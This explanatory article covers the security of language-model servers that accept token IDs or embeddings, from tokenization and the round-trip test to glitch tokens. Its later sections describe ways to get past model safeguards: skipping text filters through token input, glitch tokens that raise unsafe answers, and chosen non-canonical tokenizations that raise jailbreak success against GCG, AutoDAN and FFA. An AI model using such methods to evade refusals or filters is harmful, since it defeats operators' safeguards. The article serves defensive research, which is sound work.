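# Security of Language Models That Accept Token IDs and Embeddings as Input

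## How text reaches a language model, and where other inputs can enter

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and estimates which token comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single byte, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. The server that runs the model must convert text into these numbers before the model can process it. Most commercial services do this conversion themselves, so customers send and receive text. Some services, and much of the open-source software for running models, also let customers send the numbers directly. A few accept vectors as well, which are the lists of decimal numbers the model uses in its internal computations.

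The difference matters for security because many safeguards are designed for text. Some filters search text for forbidden phrases, and developers train classifiers to detect harmful messages using written examples. A customer who sends token IDs or embeddings may skip the stage at which the input exists as text.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user types "cat" into a chat window. The application sends the server a structured request, more or less a list with one entry, whose role is "user" and whose content is "cat". A model cannot take in a list with labelled fields, so the server applies a chat template, which turns the list into a single prompt string, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about software for training models. The template puts one marker before the word to open the user's turn and another after it to open the assistant's turn, and the model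 continues from there. If the operator has standing instructions for the model, they come first, as a system message with its own marker.

These markers are control tokens, and model families arrange them differently. Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, ends every turn with an end marker and a newline. In GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, the marker that opens the next turn also marks the end of the previous one.

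The tokenizer then encodes the server's string as token IDs. For ordinary text, most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which is easiest to follow with a vocabulary small enough to write out.

### Byte-pair encoding with six tokens

Byte-pair encoding has a training phase, which developers run once, and an encoding phase, which the tokenizer runs on every piece of text. Training starts with sample text split into the smallest units (bytes in real systems, letters here). It counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, records that join as a rule, and counts again.

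Suppose the sample text contains "ca" eight times, "at" six times and "cat" five times, each as a separate word. The starting vocabulary is c, a and t. The pair c–a occurs 8 + 5 = 13 times and a–t occurs 6 + 5 = 11 times, so the first rule joins c and a into ca. Each "cat" is now ca followed by t, so a–t occurs only in the six copies of "at", and ca–t occurs five times. The second rule therefore joins a and t into at, and the third joins ca and t into cat. If training stops here, the vocabulary has six entries, which can take the IDs c = 0, a = 1, t = 2, ca = 3, at = 4 and cat = 5.

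To encode the user's message, "cat", the tokenizer splits it into c, a, t and looks for adjacent pairs that a rule can join. The first rule fits c–a and the second fits a–t. The tokenizer applies whichever rule it learned earliest, which gives ca, t. Now only the third rule fits, and it gives cat, so the message is encoded as the single ID 5. The same steps turn "catat" into cat, at, with IDs 5 and 4.

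The order of the rules matters as much as the vocabulary. If the tokenizer applied the second rule before the first, it would turn "cat" into c, at and stop, since none of the three rules joins c to at. The fixed order gives each text one canonical segmentation, a property of byte-pair encoding that *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, mentions in passing. However, different ID sequences can decode to the same text. The IDs 3, 2 also decode to "cat", although this tokenizer never outputs them for that text.

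Real tokenizers work on the same principle, but they start from bytes so that they can encode any text, usually split the text into word-like chunks before applying the rules, and have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Control tokens, vectors and the place of the filter

Developers add control tokens by hand, since byte-pair training does not produce them, and reserve an ID for each. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one flat sequence, so control tokens are needed to mark where each part begins and ends. During post-training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, the same reserved token appears at every real turn boundary, and the model learns to treat what follows as a new turn. The model also produces a control token when its answer is complete, which signals the server to stop.

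The toy vocabulary needs two reserved IDs, 6 to open the user's turn and 7 to open the assistant's. The whole prompt for "cat" is then 6, 5, 7. In this arrangement the template writes the markers as characters, so the tokenizer has to recognise those characters and replace them with the reserved IDs. Unless the server takes precautions, the tokenizer may do the same when a user types those characters.

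The next step is a table look-up. Inside the model is an embedding matrix, E, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a list of d numbers that the model learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The server takes rows 6, 5 and 7 and stacks them:

X = (E₆, E₅, E₇), a matrix with 3 rows and d columns.

The model's layers receive only X and the positions of its rows, not the prompt's letters or token IDs. From these they compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The server picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until a stop token appears, and the tokenizer decodes the result into text. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source model server vLLM, the model can also process vectors that are not rows of its own matrix. With the toy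 vocabulary, a position can hold one of eight vectors if the input is tokens, but any list of d numbers if the input is vectors.

An input filter usually sits near the start of this path and reads the message text before the template and tokenizer process it. A guard model does much the same, using its own tokenizer. Operators seldom publish the exact arrangement. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference for one of the company's older interfaces, shows that a content filter can end an answer early, but it doesn't specify where any check on the prompt takes place. A filter that works on message text has nothing to read if the caller sends only token IDs or embeddings.

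### Four kinds of input

The standard input is a list of chat messages, to which the server applies the template. OpenAI's chat interface works this way, as do the interfaces that imitate it in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source model server. The caller chooses the words and role labels, while the server supplies the characters between turns and their token IDs.

When a caller sends a raw text prompt, the server tokenizes the string without applying a chat template, and the model continues it. OpenAI's Completions interface works this way, which suits models that complete documents rather than converse. If the caller gives no prompt, OpenAI substitutes the control token that separated documents in training, so the model starts as if at the beginning of a new document. SGLang's low-level endpoint has a similar text field, and SGLang refers callers who want automatic templates to its chat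 interface. A caller who sends raw text to a chat model has to write the turn markers as text, and the tokenizer then has to convert them to control tokens.

A caller who sends token IDs does the tokenization instead of the server. The prompt field in OpenAI's Completions interface accepts an array of token IDs, or an array of such arrays, in place of a string, and SGLang's low-level endpoint has a separate field for IDs. Wafer's *Tokenized Completions and Constrained Decoding* describes a stricter interface. Wafer hosts open-weight models, and its Completions endpoint accepts only token IDs, so anyone with text has to use the chat endpoint. The Completions endpoint serves GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and a large Qwen3.5 model. Six other models are available only through chat, because Wafer forwards those requests to other providers. The server rejects empty arrays, negative integers, booleans and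 arrays that mix IDs with strings, but none of these listed checks depends on which tokens the IDs stand for or whether any of them is a control token.

Prompt embeddings also replace the look-up. The caller sends X directly, as one row of d numbers per position. vLLM accepts these vectors in two interfaces, which give the caller different degrees of control over the prompt. In the Completions interface, the server applies no template, so the vectors must already contain the system prompt, the turn markers and everything else the model expects. In the chat interface, the vectors stand in for the content of a message, and the server inserts them into its own template. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* documents the same feature for NIM, the company's packaged model servers, but only through Completions and only when NIM runs on vLLM. The server may report such a prompt as zero tokens long, because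 it does not derive a token count from vectors. SGLang's low-level endpoint also has a field for vectors.

Not all of these are on by default. Chat and raw text need no special setting in the documentation of either open-source server. Token IDs appear to need none either, since SGLang lists the field among its ordinary parameters and vLLM describes its Completions interface as compatible with OpenAI's, whose prompt field accepts them. vLLM and NIM accept vectors only if the operator starts the server with a particular flag, and Dynamo, another NVIDIA serving product, also disables them by default. vLLM's developers warn, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!", because a tensor of the wrong shape can crash the engine. SGLang's parameter list names launch flags for some features but none for vectors, though this does not establish that a freshly started server will accept them.

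OpenAI, whose interface the others copied, has been withdrawing support for raw prompts. In July 2023 it labelled the Completions interface "legacy" and said that it had no plans to release new public models there. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models named in the interface's reference. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming retirements, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. The reference still described the token field then, and OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for customers who need a model after its shutdown. The general public, however, can now send token IDs mostly to hosts of open-weight models and to servers that people run themselves.

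### Why operators accept tokens and vectors

The best-documented reason is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of good attempts more probable. The trainer needs the exact tokens the model produced and the exact tokens that came before them, and it can't reliably recover either from text. Suppose the toy model answers with ca and then t, the IDs 3 and 2, and the log stores "cat". When the trainer encodes the log, it gets 5 and adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a real case in which a model generated the word "HAVING" as H and AVING, and the tokenizer later split it into HAV and ING.

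The same drift has other causes. When a model calls a tool, the server parses the call into a structured object and later writes it out again for the next prompt. In the example from LMSYS, the only change is a space after each comma and colon, but that is enough to change the token IDs. vLLM points out that a parser may also repair malformed output, so training doesn't correct the model's mistake. Some chat templates delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Certain test programs send terminal output back as user messages, which triggers this deletion in the middle of a task.

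Part of the remedy is for the server to return token IDs, which vLLM has done on request since version 0.10.2. Returning the IDs is enough for a trainer that treats each call to the model as a separate example. Microsoft, which develops one such trainer, notes that OpenAI's public interface does not return them. Efficient training on long tasks also requires the server to accept token IDs. A typical software-repair task takes 30 to 50 turns, and LMSYS estimates that training on the whole task as one sequence takes about a tenth of the computation of training on each turn separately. The trainer can join the turns only if each new prompt begins with exactly the tokens of everything before it, so the client has to keep the IDs and send them back to the server.

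Honest customers of a token interface therefore sometimes send sequences that no tokenizer would output, because the model generated them. An operator that rejected every such sequence would also reject these customers' requests.

A second reason is research. Zhan and colleagues studied how much of a forged turn marker's effect comes from its reserved ID and how much from its characters. In Qwen3, the twelve characters of one marker can reach the model as a single reserved token or as six ordinary ones. The researchers compared the two encodings on the same prompts, and they note that this comparison is impossible through an interface that accepts only strings. Developers who experiment with templates also need control over the input, but a raw text prompt is often enough for them. One Llama model can work with several templates, and only a caller who controls the whole prompt can choose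 freely among them.

The reasons for accepting vectors are more varied. AWS mentions cases where another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced embeddings that the model can use directly. NVIDIA lists caching of frequently used prompts, specialised embedding models and, most prominently, privacy. The customer converts sensitive text into vectors on its own premises and sends only the vectors to the server.

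The privacy claim deserves some scepticism. In NVIDIA's worked example, the client tokenizes a question, looks up the rows in the model's embedding matrix and sends them unchanged. The server holds the same matrix, so anyone with access to it can recover the tokens by comparing each vector with the matrix's rows. The match will be exact, or very close if the client rounded the numbers. Plain look-up is useful for keeping the text out of ordinary request logs, but it does not hide the text from an operator who wants to read it. A client that altered the vectors further might protect the text better, but the answers would be somewhat worse.

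### Who can send what

The four kinds of input do not by themselves identify the attacker. Someone who writes a web page that a model later reads has no account on the server. Zhan and colleagues define that attacker as a person who controls only the characters of one tool result, and not the system prompt, the user's request, the tool definitions or the server's settings. A chat user controls slightly more, and a customer who can send a raw text prompt controls more still, because that customer also writes the template, although the server still tokenizes the text.

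Customers who send token IDs or embeddings bypass the tokenizer. Every text has a token sequence, so a customer who sends token IDs can send anything a text customer could, as well as sequences that a text customer could not. A customer who sends embeddings, has a copy of the embedding matrix and may supply the whole prompt can reproduce any token sequence by sending the matching rows, and can also send vectors that match no row. Anyone can download this matrix for an open-weight model. Someone who has the full weights can run the model without a hosted service, and can also use their copy to prepare inputs for a hosted copy of the same model, within the limits of the hosted interface.

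| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | What stays with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a document the model reads | The characters of one web page, e-mail or tool result | System prompt, user's request, template, tokenizer, all filters |
| Chat user | The characters of the user's messages; through a developer interface, often the system message as well | Template, tokenizer, filters on text |
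| Token-interface customer | Every token ID in the prompt and their order, including control tokens unless the server refuses them | Embedding matrix, weights, any check on IDs, filters on the output |
| Embeddings customer | The vector at each position, for the whole prompt or for the content of one message | Weights, any check on the vectors, filters on the output |
| Holder of the weights | Tokens, vectors, template and the weights themselves | Nothing on the holder's own copy; the usual controls on a hosted copy |

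## Token sequences that no text can produce

The tokenizer alone determines which sequences a customer can submit as token IDs but not as text, so anyone with a copy of it can identify these sequences without running the model.

### The round-trip test

Let E be the encoder, the half of the tokenizer that turns text into token IDs, and D the decoder, which turns IDs back into text. (The letter E is also the usual name for the embedding matrix, as in E₅, but the encoder is a function from texts to sequences.) A tokenizer that preserves text satisfies

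D(E(t)) = t, for every text t.

Decoding a token sequence to text and encoding that text again can produce a different sequence. *FragToken* (2026), a study of inference costs, points out that the decoder only joins the tokens' bytes and never checks whether the merge rules would have produced those tokens.

A token sequence v is text-reachable if E(t) = v for some text t. Nobody can try every text, but it is enough to try the one that v decodes to:

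v is text-reachable exactly when E(D(v)) = v.

The proof takes two lines:

- If E(D(v)) = v, then D(v) is a text that the encoder turns into v.
- If v = E(t) for some text t, then D(v) = D(E(t)) = t, and so E(D(v)) = E(t) = v.

*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to decide whether a model's output is canonical.

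In the toy vocabulary, four sequences decode to "cat": [0, 1, 2] (c, a, t), [3, 2] (ca, t), [0, 4] (c, at), and [5] (cat). Only [5] is unchanged after decoding and re-encoding, so it is the only one of the four that is text-reachable.

The second line of the proof, unlike the first, relies on D(E(t)) = t. A sequence that passes the test is therefore reachable whatever the tokenizer's faults, but one that fails might still be reachable if the tokenizer alters text before encoding it. Some tokenizers do this on purpose. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for multilingual tokenizers, adopts a Unicode normal form that gives visually identical characters a single standard spelling. D(E(t)) is then the standardised text, which may differ from t. The proof still holds if the standardised text and the original encode to the same sequence, which is true whenever standardising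 twice has the same effect as standardising once. Tokenizers that add a space at the start of every text need more care. After decoding and re-encoding, the piece "ing" from the middle of a word would have a space in front and a different ID, so the test would wrongly mark it as unreachable.

Whether control tokens pass the test depends on the encoder's parsing setting. With parsing on, the encoder replaces a control token's written characters with its reserved ID, so the token passes. This result is correct for an interface whose users can type control tokens. Testing what ordinary user text can produce requires turning parsing off.

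A faulty tokenizer can let ordinary text produce a control token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of problematic vocabulary entries, found such a fault in StarCoder2, an open model for code. Its tokenizer lacked one of the bytes used by UTF-8, the standard that writes each character as one to four bytes. When a text contained that byte, the encoder replaced it with the end-of-text control token. The round-trip test with parsing off would wrongly classify this token as one that no text can produce.

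### How many sequences share one text

A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and at each gap a segmentation either cuts the text or does not. The text therefore has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, or 4 for "cat". A vocabulary allows all of them only if it contains every substring of the text, which is rare for longer texts.

The exact number of segmentations is easy to compute. Let W(j) be the number of ways to segment the first j characters, with W(0) = 1. Then W(j) is the sum of W(i) over every earlier position i from which a single token reaches j. For "catat" the values are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, so the toy vocabulary allows 8 of the 16 possible segmentations, largely because it has no entry for "ta". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) presents the same calculation as a diagram in which each position in the text is a point, each token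 is an arrow, and each path from start to end is a tokenization.

Real vocabularies also allow far fewer segmentations than the bound. "Hello, world" has 12 characters, so the bound is 2,048, but *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts only 78. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number still grows exponentially with length. Eight copies of "Hello, world" in a row have at least 78⁸ segmentations (more than 10¹⁵), only one of which is text-reachable.

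The bound assumes that tokens never split a character and that no two IDs stand for the same string. Byte-level tokenizers can split a character, so for these n must be the number of bytes. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers have separate IDs for an ordinary letter and for the byte that encodes it, and with such duplicates the total can exceed the bound.

### What the unreachable sequences are

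Non-canonical tokenizations are the largest class of these sequences, but a sequence can also contain a token that no text yields. For example, if a developer adds "ta" to the toy vocabulary as ID 8 but forgets to write a merge rule for it, the tokenizer will never output ID 8.

| Class | Example v | D(v) | E(D(v)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-canonical tokenization | 3, 2 | "cat" | 5 |
| Control token, with parsing off | The reserved ID of a Qwen3 turn marker | The marker's twelve characters | Six ordinary tokens |
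| Vocabulary entry that no text yields | 8 | "ta" | 2, 1 |
| Incomplete byte sequence | The first of the two bytes of "é" | No valid text | None, or the token for a replacement symbol |
| ID outside the vocabulary | 9 | Undefined | Undefined |

Non-canonical tokenizations consist entirely of ordinary tokens, and models often interpret them correctly. Chat models also process control tokens routinely, since every chat prompt contains them.

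Land and Bartolo ran the round-trip test on each vocabulary entry by itself to find entries that no text produces. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens failed. Such failures usually come from configuration errors or from conflicts between manually added and learned entries. A token that fails the test may still have appeared in training data. The tokenizer of OLMo, an open research model, has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which occurred in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a software library that altered how the tokenizer handled such text.

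Whether text can produce a token that holds only part of a character's bytes depends on the tokens around it. If a tokenizer splits a rare character into two tokens, neither decodes to valid text on its own, but the encoder outputs the pair for that character. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so no text can produce a sequence that contains a token for one of them.

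A model's embedding matrix often has more rows than its tokenizer has entries. An ID in the extra range decodes to no text but still selects a vector, which training has barely affected. An ID beyond the last row selects no vector, and a server that doesn't check for such IDs may crash.

### Sequences that fail for innocent reasons

A model can produce 3, 2 without an attacker by answering with ca and then t, because the merge rules play no part in its choice of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues ran two open models on tasks in German and found that between 5 and 29 per cent of the outputs were non-canonical, depending on the model and the task. They also prove that for the common tokenizer types, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever token comes next. A single unusual split therefore makes the whole answer fail the test, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. In an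 experiment with longer translations, an OpenAI model that had split a word in an unusual way used the same split for every later occurrence in 88 per cent of cases.

Joining two texts after encoding them can have the same effect. If a program encodes "ca" and "t" separately, it gets 3 and 2. Each passes the test alone, but the joined sequence 3, 2 fails. The same thing happens when a raw text prompt stops in the middle of a word and the model supplies the rest. Some joins are harmless. Encoding "ca" and "at" separately gives 3, 4, which is also how the toy encoder encodes "caat". Chatzi and colleagues note that, for byte-pair tokenizers, adding a token to a canonical sequence keeps it canonical if the new token and the one before it pass the test as a pair. So if joining two canonical sequences produces one that isn't canonical, the two tokens where they meet must fail the test as a pair.

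The complete chat prompt 6, 5, 7 also fails the test, because it contains control tokens that the server inserted. The test is informative only for the text between control tokens. Merges cannot cross a control token, so each stretch of text can be tested separately.

### Rarely trained vocabulary entries

The vocabulary also contains tokens that appeared rarely or never in training. They are known as glitch tokens because they can cause odd output, and Land and Bartolo call them under-trained. Some are also unreachable, but anyone can type most of them. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" with its leading space, is ordinary text that the GPT-2 tokenizer encodes as a single ID.

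Under-trained tokens arise because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on a smaller and different collection of text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but if it is rare in the model's training data, the model never learns what the token means. Because StarCoder2's developers published their tokenizer data, Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to a single document that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of each merge. After a tokenizer learns a long username, the fragment from the previous step stays in the vocabulary even though it almost never occurs alone.

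Land and Bartolo identified suspect tokens by examining the model's weights. Most of the models in their study have a separate output matrix, which, like the embedding matrix, has one row per token and scores every token as a candidate for the next position. In these models, the training text changes a token's row in the embedding matrix only when it contains that token. If a token never occurs, its row stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. An unusually short row therefore marks its token as suspect.

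Some models use the same matrix for both purposes, and for these the researchers relied on direction instead of length. Each training step pushes down the scores of all the wrong candidates. Tokens that are never the right answer receive almost the same push every time, so their rows end up pointing the same way. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to obtain a reference vector u. They then computed for each row w the cosine distance

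1 − (w · u) / (|w| |u|),

which is close to 0 for a row that points in the same direction as u.

These measures only rank tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained. To confirm the candidates, the researchers took the top 2 per cent of each vocabulary, excluding incomplete bytes and unreachable entries, and tested each token with three prompts that make the model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. One prompt imitates the log of a device that echoes its input. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent on all three prompts. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could also compare the measures with how often each token occurred in training, and the measures tracked this frequency over ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 tokens in the vocabulary confirmed 191 as under-trained, compared with 175 when they tested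 only the top 2 per cent.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed, as share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B (GPT-2's tokenizer) | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B (GPT-NeoX's tokenizer) | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
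| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

The counts in the table fit this explanation. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, has the fewest such entries, while GPT-J and OLMo, which reuse existing tokenizers, have many more. These counts are lower limits, and for some models they are probably well below the true numbers. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83 per cent of the tested entries failed, so failures probably continue past the 2 per cent cutoff for testing.

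In a small experiment on tokenizer design, Rana and colleagues trained two versions of a model with a billion weights, using tokenizers that shared the first 90 per cent of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the rest with more word pieces and the other with common multi-word phrases. The version with phrases had far fewer vocabulary entries whose vectors resembled those of unused tokens. They compared only the vectors, not the models' behaviour.

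### What models did with them

Land and Bartolo tested commercial models, whose weights are secret, by asking them to reformat a list of strings in a piece of Python code and to copy each string exactly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Some replaced a string with another and then could not tell the two apart, and some fell into repetition. One entry seemed to make GPT-4o, which has a different tokenizer, end its text. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates, but none of them caused failures in the Claude 3 models.

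Those models are now old, and later work has mostly changed the method of detection. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) detects glitch tokens by their tendency to cluster in the embedding space, but in its own evaluation the method finds only about 63 per cent of them on average. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) drops assumptions about embeddings and searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

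The fullest audit of recent models is *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested every vocabulary entry of ten models, including members of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families. It asked each model to repeat the entry, spell it character by character and count its characters, and labelled the entry a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this standard, glitch tokens make up between 11.9 per cent (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5 per cent (Mistral-7B) of a model's vocabulary.

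These shares are far above the 2024 ones, mostly because the two studies define such entries differently. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 entries in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues label 22,026 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Counting only failures on the repetition task leaves 11,733, still 21 times as many. Tang and colleagues count any copy with a wrong byte as a failure, whereas an entry in the 2024 study had to be nearly impossible for the model to produce. The newer test also measures the model's skill, since Llama 3.1 70B uses the same tokenizer as the 8B model but fails on 6,148 fewer entries. Tang and colleagues reply that the failures are largely specific to particular tokens, because at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes the counting task. Even so, their set is better described as entries the model handles badly than as entries it never saw in training.

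Some of these failures also occur in practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and placed them in questions about named entities, sentences to copy and code to complete. For 70.7 per cent of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. Glitch tokens matter much less in ordinary use. They appeared in 1.9 per cent of the questions across four standard benchmarks. The researchers could replace the glitch token in 489 questions, and doing so changed the outcome of seven.

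Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens by local retokenization. They leave the tokenizer as it is and, after encoding, swap each known glitch token for another sequence that decodes to the same bytes. This repaired 85 per cent of the entries on average. Deleting the merge rule that creates a faulty entry does not work well, because other tokens need the same rule. In Qwen3.8, removing the rule for the fragment "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building the healthy token "Infrastructure", and deleting all such rules raised the overall failure rate. A retokenized prompt is non-canonical, so it fails the round-trip test even though the user typed ordinary text and the server made the change.

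### Odd output and security harm

Most of the evidence so far concerns reliability. garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, attaches security labels to its glitch-token probe, but the probe's stated goal is to "make the model fail to repeat a word". This failure becomes a security problem only when something depends on the copy, such as a program that looks up a record by a name the model has garbled. Land and Bartolo mention that under-trained tokens might help users bypass a model's safeguards, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

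Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, following the procedure of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters in 93 per cent of cases. The unmodified models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of the requests. When the team replaced the inserted tokens with other token sequences that produce the same text, the share fell to 6.1 per cent, so the difference of about 17 percentage points comes from the tokens. This is evidence of harm, and the effect is larger than one might expect from tokens that usually just cause a misspelt name. However, the team was evaluating its own repair, and we cannot tell from the two figures how often the models would have answered the same requests with nothing inserted.

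The experiment also provides little evidence about token interfaces in particular. The repair acts on tokens that the encoder outputs, so the attacker in this test needs only text input, and a text filter would see both the harmful request and the strange string inside it. A token interface also lets an attacker submit vocabulary entries that no text produces. Some of these are untrained too, such as the emoji tokens in Command R. Land and Bartolo left all of these unreachable entries out of their behavioural tests because they could not build the prompts automatically.

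## One text in many tokenizations

A non-canonical tokenization combines common tokens in sequences that are rare in training. With the toy vocabulary, ca and t would each appear often in the training data but hardly ever side by side, because the tokenizer joins them into cat.

Such a pair is dangerous when the model reads it well enough to answer a harmful request but does not refuse as it would with the usual split. If the model cannot read the pair, the customer who sent it just gets a worse answer, and if it treats the pair exactly like cat, the split changes nothing. Researchers have therefore measured how much of a model's ability and refusal behaviour remains when text is split unusually.

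### How well models read unusual splits

*Broken Tokens?* ran the broadest test in English, giving three chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights, the questions from 20 standard benchmarks. The text stayed exactly the same, and only the tokens varied. Random splits broke canonical tokens into smaller pieces at random, and character-level splits made every character its own token. The paper then measured the share of its usual score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

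| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The higher a model's ordinary accuracy, the better it handled unusual splits. All three models kept more of their score on short-answer questions than on multiple choice. The researchers suggest this is because a model writes its own output in the normal tokenization, which soon gives it some familiar text to work from.

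These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Winogrande offers two options per question, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Under random splits, OLMo-2's score on Winogrande fell from 58.6 to 50.8 per cent, yet this counts as keeping 87 per cent of its score. The raw scores are more informative. On a set of difficult school science questions, OLMo-2 dropped from 77.0 to 39.6 per cent, while Qwen-2.5 lost 1.8 points.

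Tests in English alone also overstate how robust the models are. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. Under random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8 per cent of its usual score on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 9.9 per cent. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Unusual splits are normally longer than the canonical one, which might alone explain the loss. But when Ghosh and Jyothi reran one benchmark using only splits within 5 per cent of the canonical length, most of the loss remained, which suggests that where the cuts fall also matters.

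An unusual split works better for a few tasks. The Llama-3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. *Broken Tokens?* grouped them from the right instead, as in 1,000,000, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Using one token per character raised its accuracy at saying what a piece of code does from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent, and at counting letters in a word from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent.

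The researchers designed these tasks to reward attention to spelling or digit position, and even there the gains are not dependable. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling skills, the same model scored 15.3 points lower with one token per character. Still, the arithmetic result gives honest customers one more reason to want a token interface. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) provides another. It reports giving the chat version of OLMo-2-7B several tokenizations of the same programming problem and counting a success if any of the answers worked. This solved some problems that repeated attempts with the canonical tokenization did not, although it could do worse on easy problems.

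### Whether models still refuse

Geh and colleagues studied both questions together, and they needed a way to say how far a split lies from the canonical one. They used an edit distance in which inserting a token costs 1 and deleting a token costs nothing. For a canonical sequence v and another sequence u with the same text, this amounts to

d(v, u) = |u| − L(v, u),

where |u| is the number of tokens in u and L(v, u) is the largest number of tokens that the two sequences share in the same order. The canonical split of "catat" is cat, at. The split cat, a, t keeps one token and adds two, so its distance is 2. Splitting the text into five single letters keeps nothing and gives the maximum distance, 5.

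Their test of retained meaning has 15 four-choice questions, five at each of three levels of difficulty. At every distance they drew 128 random splits and checked how often the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. The models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with one, two and seven billion weights respectively. Accuracy declined gradually as the distance grew, and was only slightly lower for splits near the canonical one. Because 15 questions is a very small test, the result is credible mainly because it agrees with the results on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*.

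Geh and colleagues then took one request for malicious software and sampled answers to it in the same way at each distance from the canonical split. The canonical split tended to produce the least compliance. For Llama 3, compliance rose with distance and then fell, and they attribute the fall to the gradual loss of meaning. For OLMo 2, it kept rising. They drew these splits at random and had not yet searched for effective ones.

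StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1. Refusals score 0, as do answers that don't refuse but offer nothing useful. Answers score higher the more accurately and relevantly they fulfil the harmful request. The average score is not an attack success rate, because an average of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully useful to the attacker or that half of them were half useful.

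The main experiment used a search to find an effective tokenization of each request. The search started from one tokenization, made small changes to it and kept whichever version made a compliant opening to the answer most probable. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The other attacks in the table all change the text. GCG adds a string of characters chosen by an optimiser, AutoDAN adds wording before and after the request and improves it by an evolutionary search, and FFA puts the request into a fixed deceptive template.

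| Input | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in its canonical tokenization | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| Request in a chosen tokenization | .275 | .150 | .214 |
| GCG | .073 | .170 | .044 |
| AutoDAN | .060 | .429 | .239 |
| FFA | .022 | .109 | .447 |
| AutoDAN with a chosen tokenization | .099 | .390 | .670 |

Choosing the tokenization multiplied the score by 7 to 14 without changing the text of the request. It was the strongest single attack only on Llama 3. The plain-text attack AutoDAN scored almost three times as high on Gemma 2, and FFA, also a plain-text attack, scored twice as high on OLMo 2. Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained Llama 3, on purpose or not, against attacks that were already known. Combining the methods raised the score greatly on OLMo 2 and lowered it slightly on Gemma 2.

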